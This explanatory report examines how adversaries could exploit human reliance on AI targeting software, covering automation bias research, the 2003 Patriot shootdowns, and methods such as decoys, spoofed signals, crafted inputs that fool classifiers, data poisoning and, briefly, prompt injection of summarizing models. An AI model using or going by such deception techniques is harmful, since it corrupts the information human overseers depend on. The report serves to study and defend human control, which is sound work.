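# How adversaries could exploit human reliance on AI to undermine human control in military operations

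## What is human control in AI-assisted military decisions, and how can an opponent attack it?

In the military use of artificial intelligence, human control is the principle that people decide when an armed force attacks and whom it attacks. Most targeting software now in use satisfies this principle on paper. It searches sensor data and proposes a target, which an operator then accepts, changes or rejects. The operator is the person who reviews the output, whether an analyst, a crew member or a commander. Such software is usually called a decision-support system because it analyses data and recommends or ranks options for a person to decide on. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, can select and attack a target without further approval once someone has activated it.

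A reviewer protects against a machine's mistakes only as far as they can notice them. An opponent, here the enemy force or agency that tries to mislead, overload or discredit the other side's AI-assisted decisions, can therefore attack this ability as well as troops and equipment. If the opponent can influence what appears on the operator's screen, it may also be able to influence the operator's order, while the operator breaks no rule and formally stays in charge.

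### Where armed forces use these systems

Decision-support systems date back to the 1970s, when they relied on complex decision trees, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Developers have since moved towards training the software on large amounts of data.

The main case in 2026 is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. The current system combines large volumes of surveillance data, picks out possible targets and suggests them to military staff. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That average of roughly one target every 86 seconds does not measure how long anyone looked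 at a given target, since many people can review targets in parallel and planners may have prepared some long before.

One strike in that war hit an elementary school in the city of Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* estimates that it killed 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The reported causes are all on the American side and do not include Iranian deception.

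Israel and Ukraine are the other well-reported cases. The magazines +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli military used systems named Gospel and Lavender to list bombing targets in Gaza, and Ukraine has used Palantir's MetaConstellation, which merges data from many sensors. The Pentagon has over 300 AI projects under development, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of these projects, and six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in real operations.

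### One recommendation, from the scene to the strike

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a truck under a line of trees, and the truck has what look like rocket tubes on its back. Several steps come between that footage and a missile strike on the truck, and the people involved can check something different at each step.

The operator usually cannot inspect the scene in person and may be hundreds of kilometres away. They rely instead on a sensor's record of it, such as a camera image, radar echoes or a radio signal. A good display shows which sensor made the record and when, and the operator can sometimes ask for a second pass from another angle. Studying the existing record more closely cannot reveal what the sensor failed to register.

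The system then merges the record with other data. MetaConstellation, as Wood and colleagues describe it, takes in satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. Merging helps because a radio intercept may confirm what a blurred image only suggests, but it also makes it harder for the operator to trace each item to its source. If an old map entry marks the clearing as a military site, the operator can't tell how old the entry is unless the system has kept the date and shows it.

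Next, an image-recognition model compares the truck with patterns from its training data and returns a label and a score, say "rocket launcher, 0.94". The score reflects how well the image fits the label and is not a measured probability that the truck is a launcher. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) lists three obstacles to checking such an output: high accuracy in tests does not predict the result in a single case, AI systems make some errors that a person would easily avoid, and much of the processing is opaque. The operator can compare the label with the image but can rarely retrace how the model arrived at the label.

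The display turns the output into something a person can act on: a marker on a map, a cropped image, a place in a ranked list, or sometimes a short written summary. An object that the model did not flag has no marker and no place in the list, so the operator would have to go back to the raw video to find it.

In the review that follows, the operator can in principle study the image, look for a second source, ask for more surveillance or refuse, but these checks take time. One source told the Israeli magazines that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender marked, mainly to make sure it was a man. Amoroso and colleagues find a similar difficulty in nuclear early warning, where a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive and checking a fast machine's output may use up the time it saves for the decision.

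The commander who authorises the strike judges its legality, its military value and the danger to civilians, typically from a summary, which may say that the software identified a launcher and an analyst confirmed it. The commander may take these as two independent confirmations when both rest on the same image. After the strike, someone assesses the damage, often with the same kinds of sensor, and a burnt-out dummy can enter the records as a destroyed launcher.

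### The loop and the standards of control

Discussions of human control often describe a person's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to Pentagon categories. With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon needs no intervention after activation. If an inattentive operator does nothing about the truck, the attack goes ahead with a human on the loop but not with a human in the loop.

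These terms specify a person's place in a procedure but not how much the person understands. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, studied air defence systems, loitering munitions (small aircraft that circle until they find a target and then crash into it) and decision-support systems. She concludes that keeping a person in or on the loop does not by itself ensure high-quality control. Air defence operators often have a couple of seconds to decide and limited insight into how the system works.

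Meaningful human control requires people to understand a decision to use force and be able to change it, not merely approve it. The idea developed in the debate on autonomous weapons, and Amoroso and colleagues argue for extending it to decision-support systems, where human control can be reduced to routine approval. There is no agreed test for whether control is meaningful. Bode finds broad agreement on the principle but little on its substance, and warns that decades of practice have quietly made a reduced form of control acceptable.

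The United States uses the term "human judgment" instead of "human control". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. "Judgment" concerns how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, so a commander can satisfy the rule by assessing an area and then releasing a weapon that picks its own targets there.

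Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in a note on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, states that the requirement does not mean a human must be in the loop. The directive's text supports the Congressional Research Service's reading, since it contains a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets without further operator input.

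The directive may not apply to software like Maven at all. It covers weapons that use autonomy to point out possible targets to an operator, but it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so a separate program that recommends targets for any weapon seems to fall outside it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders would belong.

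The rules are also changing. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine. NDTV reports that the revised doctrine describes an expected move from humans in the loop to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

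### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a harmless truck that the software labels a launcher. In an error of omission, the operator misses a real launcher, visible in the raw video, because the software did not flag it. Experiments have measured how often people make both errors. Any standard of control based on approval is hard to apply to omissions, because the operator receives no recommendation to approve or refuse.

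Amoroso and colleagues define the bias more narrowly, as deferring to the machine despite warning signs or retrievable information to the contrary. By this definition, an operator who approves an attack on a flawless dummy without opening contradictory photographs from the day before, which were one click away, shows the bias. If no contrary evidence was within reach, the operator was unlucky, and better habits would not have prevented the mistake.

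Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is correct or known to be reliable. Calibrated reliance lies between the two and means trusting a system as much as its accuracy in current conditions justifies.

Trust is hard to calibrate mainly because it must match the model's accuracy under present conditions, which an opponent can change. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, of which 95 are right, and operators have learned to trust it accordingly. The opponent then puts out dummies, which lead the model to make 90 more recommendations, all wrong. Now 95 of 190 recommendations are right, so accuracy has fallen from 95 per cent to 50. The operators behave as before, but they now trust the model more than its accuracy warrants, which is automation bias.

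### The same truck, three times

In the first version of the earlier example, the truck under the trees belongs to a farmer and carries irrigation pipes, but the model labels it a rocket launcher. Nobody intended this error. Engineers can estimate how often such errors occur, and operators can allow for them. Press investigations cited by Amoroso and colleagues reported an error rate of about 10 per cent of cases for the Israeli systems in Gaza.

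Now suppose the truck is a decoy that the opponent built to look like a real target on sensors. The model again reports a launcher. But the operator notices that no wheel tracks lead to the spot, checks earlier images, sees that the vehicle has never moved, and rejects the recommendation. The opponent has fooled the model, but human control has worked. People and models tend to fail on different things, which is the best argument for having a person review the model's recommendations.

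In the last version, the operator looks at the same decoy, decides the picture fits the label, and approves. The commander authorises the strike, and a missile destroys the plywood decoy. The attacking force has used a scarce weapon, may have revealed its firing position, and wrongly believes the enemy has one fewer launcher. If the false evidence had pointed to an inhabited house, the strike would have killed the people inside.

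That approval had every formal element of control, since a trained person looked at the evidence, had the authority to refuse, and decided. Bode defines human agency as the capacity to understand the context, deliberate, and act on the decision in a way that ensures responsibility. The operator lacked the capacity to understand the context because the opponent had supplied it. The White House memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. The operator had that ability throughout, but it was little help because there was no visible reason to use it.

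An opponent can also choose which errors to cause. Many accidental errors look absurd to a human reviewer, but an opponent who wants the operator's approval will look for errors that fool the model and also seem plausible to people, and will repeat whatever works. A review that catches most accidental errors may therefore catch far fewer deliberate ones. An error rate from peacetime tests is a poor guide to how many of either kind a review will catch.

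Deceiving an operator does not necessarily undermine human control. The Allies fooled German commanders with inflatable tanks in 1944, but those commanders still controlled their forces. The same is arguably true today when an operator would have believed a decoy without any software. The case for a loss of control is stronger when an AI system's label persuades the operator to skip a check that would have exposed the decoy. It is stronger still when many units use the same model, because a trick that works once may work on all of them. US Department of Defense policy treats the problem as one of system performance, listing spoofing and decoys among the causes of "failure", alongside human error and faulty human-machine interaction.

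### Three routes to the operator

In deception, the opponent puts false information into the chain and relies on the operator to approve the result. The opponent can place decoys at the scene or spoof a sensor, which means sending false signals, such as a false satellite position, that the receiver takes for genuine. Data poisoning corrupts the data that an AI system learns from or consults. Where a language model summarizes reports, the opponent can try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the reports for the model to follow.

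Overload attacks people's ability to review information, while leaving the information itself mostly or entirely unchanged. Its main form is saturation, which means presenting more objects, signals or alerts than the system and its operators can examine. If 200 trucks appear in an hour and the staff can examine only 40 properly, they must approve the rest based only on the system's output, let them go, or fall behind.

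Induced distrust works through algorithm aversion. The opponent exposes the system's mistakes, provokes false alarms or spreads doubt about its reliability, so that operators reject sound advice. Deception has the opposite aim, but plywood decoys can serve both. An operator who has learned that the last two launchers the system flagged were dummies has good reason to hesitate over the next one, which may be real.

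## Why do people accept wrong advice from a machine?

Operators often approve a machine's wrong results even when no enemy is trying to deceive them. Much of the research on automation bias comes from settings without an adversary, such as cockpits, control rooms and hospitals. Most of the explanations involve habits that serve people well as long as the machine is usually right, and do not depend on operators being lazy or careless.

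### How reliance builds up

People use advice from machines because it saves effort. Without software, an operator looking at the truck under the trees would have to work out what it is from the tubes, the chassis, the wheel tracks and whatever stands nearby. Once the screen shows the label "rocket launcher", the operator can do something easier and just check whether anything in the picture rules a launcher out. A truck carrying irrigation pipes would pass that check. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka called this a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the person uses the machine's answer as a shortcut and stops looking for evidence.

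People also watch a system less closely once it has worked well for a while. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, tried the company's Autopilot driving software. He wrote in an email that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites this as an example of how experience with a capable system can lead to too much trust.

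*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the same problem in air defence. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who followed the US Army's Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, writes that long periods without a failure lull operators into skipping checks they would otherwise make. Even operators who believe in checking struggle to stay alert for hours while nothing happens. The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

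People also lose skills when a machine takes over the work that maintained them. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over in an emergency demands more skill than the routine work did, but the operator now gets less practice.

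The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is a frequent example of how people can lose skills they don't practise. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the aircraft and did not recover, despite the computer's stall warnings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report the concern that automation had eroded pilots' flying skills, but they also mention a flurry of confusing alerts, so lost practice may not fully explain the crash. An image analyst who has spent two years confirming the software's labels could similarly lose the ability to find a launcher in unlabelled footage, and would then miss more of the targets that the software fails to flag.

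Finally, checking advice usually takes more time and effort than accepting it. Accepting takes a click, while a proper check may take two minutes and a call to another unit. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, an operator who checks everything spends an average of 40 minutes for each error found. At 99 per cent, that rises to more than three hours. Operators facing an incoming missile may also be killed if they take the time to check.

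### Why a more accurate system makes errors harder to catch

All of these pressures grow as the machine improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which concluded that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Seeing an aid fail occasionally prompts users to check its advice.

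Even attentive operators can accept wrong advice, because a model more accurate than they are will usually be right when the two disagree. Suppose an operator can label 90 per cent of vehicles correctly without help, and labels 1,000 of them alongside a model that is right 95 per cent of the time. If the two make their mistakes independently and there are only two possible labels, they will disagree about 140 vehicles. The model will be right about 95 of these and the operator about 45, so an operator who has no time for further checks should side with the model. With a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, they will disagree about 108 vehicles, and the operator will be right about only nine, or one in twelve.

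Now suppose that decoys again drag the model's accuracy down to 50 per cent, while the operator sees as well as before. They will disagree about 500 vehicles, and the operator will be right about 450 of them. Siding with the model, which was the sensible rule a day earlier, now gives the wrong answer in nine disagreements out of ten. Nothing on the display need have changed. (A decoy that also fools the human eye would make matters worse, because there would be fewer disagreements to alert anyone.)

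Over-reliance does not justify fielding a worse model, but it can make a better one more vulnerable to attack. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose operators catch 90 per cent of the errors of a model that is wrong 200 times in 1,000, but only 30 per cent of the errors of one that is wrong ten times in 1,000. They miss 20 errors with the poor model and seven with the good one, so the good one is better in ordinary use. If an opponent then adds 100 false targets and the catch rates stay the same, ten get past the operators with the poor model and 70 with the good one. Commanders who look only at total errors in peacetime will not see this difference.

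### A large experiment with the public

Experiments on automation bias have tended to use small American samples, and few have involved military tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden, on an aircraft-identification task.

Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They had five practice rounds, with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, they had either ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or entirely hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct. They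 also varied how they described the adviser, telling some participants that it had been extensively tested and trained and others that it was still being tested and trained.

The main result is that people with a middling background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. The researchers measured background by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and practical experience. In their statistical model, people with the least background changed their answer 20 per cent of the time, those with a middling background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. In the raw averages, the rate peaked at about the sample's average level of background, so the people most inclined to follow the AI were fairly ordinary members of the public.

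These figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. People who follow advice readily will also correct some of their own mistakes, so a rate of 25 per cent does not by itself show over-reliance. A second analysis, which comes closer to measuring over-reliance, found that among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. Together, the results make it likely that a little knowledge of AI can increase over-reliance, but the evidence is indirect.

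Participants also deferred to human advisers. When the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, they changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI. They changed them more often for the AI only when the adviser was still in testing. People also deferred more in the harder rounds, and those who had got every practice round wrong followed AI advice more often than those with a perfect score (over 25 per cent of the time, against 18). An operator who is unsure what the picture shows is therefore easier to sway, whether the advice comes from a person or an AI.

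### West Point cadets and civilians

The earlier survey sampled members of the public, who do not approve air strikes. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The researchers counted errors only in rounds where the advice came from an AI and the picture showed enough for participants to verify the answer. This gave 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. The researchers classed this as automation bias. They classed a failure to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion, which was about equally common in both groups, at 44.4 per cent of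 the same trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians.

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent figures understate the danger of wrong advice because they include many trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Kahn and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model to only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes towards it. They estimated that the chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

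If an opponent got 200 false recommendations onto operators' screens, operators would accept about 17 of them at the cadets' rate (9 to 24, given the model's margin of error) and about 36 at the civilians' rate (30 to 43). These figures may be too low, because the experiment did not record automation bias when a participant's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it. A real operator who made the same mistake as the AI would still approve the strike.

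The aversion figures deserve less weight than the bias figures. The 236 cadets each had five of the easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519 trials, almost exactly the 516 that the researchers counted. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and then had the AI agree would be counted as failing to follow correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer. The two groups' similar rates, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent, are therefore weak evidence of how much either group distrusted machines.

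The gap in automation bias looks more reliable, though its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suspect West Point's training, which includes instruction in AI, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task in practice, getting 77 per cent of rounds right against the civilians' 52, and took the test three years after the civilians did. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores and AI background, and neither factor predicted errors on its own. This last result does not contradict the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found, because the later model tested only for a straight-line effect and covered a narrower group of people.

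Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The civilians' rates were almost the same under both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust. But the experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a reputation that could not help them judge whether a particular piece of advice was right. An opponent who found a weakness in a well-tested system could benefit from this trust, because the system would still have its good reputation.

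The stakes in the experiment were also lower than in war, because the cadets worked at desks and their wrong answers put no lives at risk. They were volunteers, 236 of the 529 whom the researchers invited. Every cadet received advice before they could revise an answer, so the experiment could not measure errors of omission. The wrong advice was random rather than chosen to look convincing.

Participants judged the aircraft before they saw the advice, so each of them had an independent opinion to defend. This may have helped them resist wrong advice more than any other feature of the experiment. Targeting software usually shows the image and its label together. Wrong advice was also common in the experiment, and participants had no chance to get used to a system that had been right for months. The rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are therefore a poor guide to what tired operators would do with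 a system they had come to trust.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented case of this comes from the US-led invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in March and April 2003, killing three airmen. Patriot tracks objects in the air by radar, classifies them and guides missiles to intercept them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

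Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw a symbol on their screen showing a missile coming straight at them. They queried it with the identification system, which sends a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

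The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the many causes that the British inquiry found. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending jet met them.

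The inquiry also criticized the Army's training, which had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system but had not focused on recognizing false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense."

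The crew trusted the computer too much, but this was hardly automation bias in the narrower sense that Amoroso and colleagues use, because the crew had almost no information that contradicted the computer. Their one independent check, the identification query, seemed to confirm the computer's error.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to add a second check before firing. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare to fire, and the system fired automatically. The interceptor's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot.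 The officer had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode.

Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs on some points. It said that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and the centre ordered the launch. Each report made people at the other sites "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

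The shootdowns also show how a low error rate can mislead. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one in 20,000 flights, but they were also two of the American batteries' 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. When friendly flights outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even very rare misclassifications can make up a large share of the alarms. An operator who correctly believes that the system rarely errs may therefore be wrong to trust a particular alarm.

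The board blamed the identification system, which had also performed poorly in exercises, and the lack of a shared air picture. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack better than the war the crews were fighting.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the crews' trust to decisions others had made years before. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training and procedures did not account for this. The system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged a culture of firing early and trusting it without question. Training relied on rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley calls the result automation bias but warns against blaming the crews, who had largely done what the Army taught them.

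Lost practice also played a part. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing from that year, which said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had "atrophied". The choice of training was as much a cause as the automation itself.

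None of these inquiries attributed either shootdown to Iraqi deception. The false evidence came from a faulty transponder and accidental radar interference. An opponent who could create such evidence deliberately would have found many of the other conditions for a mistaken shootdown already in place, including crews under orders to trust the system, very little time to decide and no good second source of information.

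Such trust depends partly on policy. The US Navy's AEGIS air defence system automates much the same tasks as Patriot, but the Navy has several trained sailors work on identifying a track and has long favoured their judgment over the computer's. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns sailors that the identification equipment may be malfunctioning. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. The Navy's approach carries the risk that crews will override the computer when it is right. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that AEGIS had correctly identified as civilian.

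## How can false targets and corrupted data mislead the operator through the machine?

A chain of accidents put a false missile symbol on the Patriot crew's screen in 2003. An opponent can try to produce the same result deliberately by changing what the sensors record or what the software has learned.

### What the display leaves out

A scout who sees a shape under the trees at dusk can report "possibly a launcher, but the light was bad", so whoever reads the report knows about the doubt. A classifier, the part of the software that sorts objects into categories, turns the same shape into a label and a number. The number can leave out the doubt that matters most when someone is trying to deceive the system, even though it looks like a measure of doubt.

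Many classifiers calculate how strongly an image matches each of their labels, then convert these match values into shares that add up to one. Each label's share is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its match value, divided by the total for all labels. If the truck under the trees gets 5 for "rocket launcher", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "tractor", the launcher's share is 0.94, which is the score on the operator's screen. If the drone films a crude plywood copy that matches every label less well, with values of 2, −1 and −2, the launcher's share is still 0.94, because only the gaps between the values affect it. The model has no label for "plywood copy", so it assigns the closest one it has, and the operator sees the same score for a poor match as for a good one. Developers can add a check for objects that match no label well, though a good copy would pass it.

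An operator who went back to the image might still notice the plywood. But according to a 2022 U.S. Naval Institute article, the volume of sensor data will push people towards checking the machine's outputs instead of its inputs. Unmanned systems will alert them only to the kinds of target that the software has been trained to find. An opponent can therefore put a false object among the alerts or keep a real one out of them.

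The operator is further removed from the evidence when several models work in sequence. Jacob Simpson described such a design in 2020 in The Forge, a website of the Australian Department of Defence. In the first stage, separate models analyse images, text and signals. The second stage merges their results into one overall picture, the third predicts the enemy's next move, and the last recommends a response. An error at any stage carries through to every later stage. A commander who asks why the system recommends moving a battery may learn that it predicts an attack, but not that the prediction depends on one doubtful photograph.

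### Decoys and altered signatures

Sensors recognise an object by its signature, a pattern such as its shape, heat, sound or radar echo. A decoy copies the signature of a real target. If it works, the machine adds a false entry to the operator's list, with an ordinary label and score. The cropped picture beside the entry is little help if the decoy is good enough to fool people too. Camouflage hides or changes a target's signature, so the machine may leave the target off the list or label a launcher as a harmless lorry.

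Cheap decoys often fail to behave like real equipment. In the earlier example, the operator rejected a decoy because it had never moved and no wheel tracks led to it. Decoy makers are trying to fix this weakness. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, the Chinese company JX Gauss advertises full-scale inflatable decoys of radar vehicles, with remote-controlled moving parts. Another company, Huaqin Technology, markets camouflage that covers visual, infrared and radar signatures together.

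Decoys that work on several sensors at once undermine one of the operator's best reasons for confidence, which is agreement between sensors. Such agreement is persuasive because accidental errors rarely coincide. Suppose a camera model and a radar model each flag 90 per cent of real launchers and 5 per cent of ordinary trucks, and make their mistakes independently. Among ten launchers and 990 trucks, both models will flag about eight launchers and two or three trucks, so about 77 per cent of their joint alerts are right. The opponent then adds 20 decoys that look the same as real launchers on both camera and radar. Both models flag about 16 of these, so only about 30 per cent of the joint alerts are now real launchers, although the operator still sees two sensors in agreement.

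A sensor that the deceiver did not plan for can still expose the trick. PLA Daily (2021), the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), reported that an artillery squad failed a camouflage test after always doing well in earlier ones. Four years before, a sergeant in its brigade had designed a frame for hiding the guns quickly, and it had worked in every test since. This time the examiners switched from ordinary drone photographs to infrared images, which showed a gun's engine under the netting. The squad leader understood what had gone wrong only when he saw the images.

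The squad experimented for a month, found a solution and passed. An extra sensor therefore gives the defender an advantage only until the opponent adapts to it. The newspaper published the story to criticize unrealistic tests, and the squad leader wondered how long the unit would have kept using the frame if the examiners had not changed their method.

### Spoofed signals

Spoofing can mislead the operator with false signals, without a physical decoy. A receiver that accepts false satellite signals still calculates a precise position, but the wrong one, so the software may show a real unit where it isn't. False radar returns can create a track where no object exists. The operator sees a sharp symbol at exact coordinates, which can look more trustworthy than a blurred photograph even when less evidence supports it. A camera pointed at the location could expose the error, as could a jump or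 turn in the track's history that no real vehicle could make.

Checking can be dangerous, however. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes a false radio call during the fighting around the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk. Maurin, who worked in a command post there and later founded a company that makes decoys, knew that Russian forces were listening to Ukrainian radio, but he did not know who held a trench that his side planned to occupy the next day. On the night of 5 January 2025, he radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to search the trench.

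The Russians were right to check, and the check would have shown them that the call was false, but it also showed the Ukrainians which side held the trench. Any army that verifies doubtful signals by sending a patrol or switching on a radar faces this problem, with or without AI. Maurin describes what happened at the trench as a human reaction. If software had transcribed the call and marked Ukrainian infantry on a map, a distant operator might have accepted the marker without sending anyone to look, and ordered artillery fire on the Russians' own position.

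### Inputs crafted to make a classifier err

Decoys and false signals can fool people as well as machines. Researchers have also found changes that fool a classifier but hardly affect a person. These changes work because a model learns whatever features separate the categories in its training data, and these may not be the features that people use. The U.S. Naval Institute article gives the example of a model trained on pictures in which every warship is grey and every container ship is black, blue or green. Such a model might rely on hull colour, and would then mistake a repainted destroyer for a container ship.

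The article's other examples come from civilian research. A few pieces of tape made a stop sign register as a speed-limit sign, though a person would still have recognised the stop sign. Specially made glasses frames led a face-recognition system to identify the wearer as someone else, and small changes to the sound of a song caused speech-recognition software to detect a command to open a door.

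Crafted inputs are a greater danger to human control when they hide real targets than when they create false ones. If an opponent makes the software call a bus a launcher, the operator gets an alert with a picture of the bus. This is the kind of error that human review catches best, provided the operator looks at the picture before the label. If the opponent hides a launcher, the software raises no alert and nobody opens the picture, although anyone who did would see the launcher at once. People can find what the software missed only if someone regularly examines footage that produced no alerts, or if a second model with a different design flags the object.

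These methods are also harder to use in war than the civilian examples suggest. An opponent normally can't access the other side's model or see its outputs, so they have to practise on their own model and hope it makes the same mistakes. The U.S. Naval Institute article adds that markings on a ship would have to work from above as well as from the side. In 2022 it reported plenty of public research on fooling visual and acoustic models, but no known equivalent for radar. None of the examples shows a military classifier being defeated in the field by an input designed to fool it.

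### Data poisoning

The methods above change what a sensor records in a particular place, while data poisoning can affect every later judgment that relies on the corrupted data. PLA Daily (2020) listed data poisoning among the dangers of using AI in war, warning that algorithms built on large amounts of data remain fragile when some of that data is harmful.

Simpson distinguishes two ways to corrupt training data. An intruder can insert false examples into an opponent's files, which requires access to them. But a country can also deceive its opponent's intelligence services, so that the opponent unknowingly creates flawed training data. No army has real data on a war that has not happened, so developers have to simulate much of it from what their analysts believe about the enemy. If those beliefs are wrong, the training data will be wrong too, and the model's predictions will probably be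 worst in the opening phase of a war.

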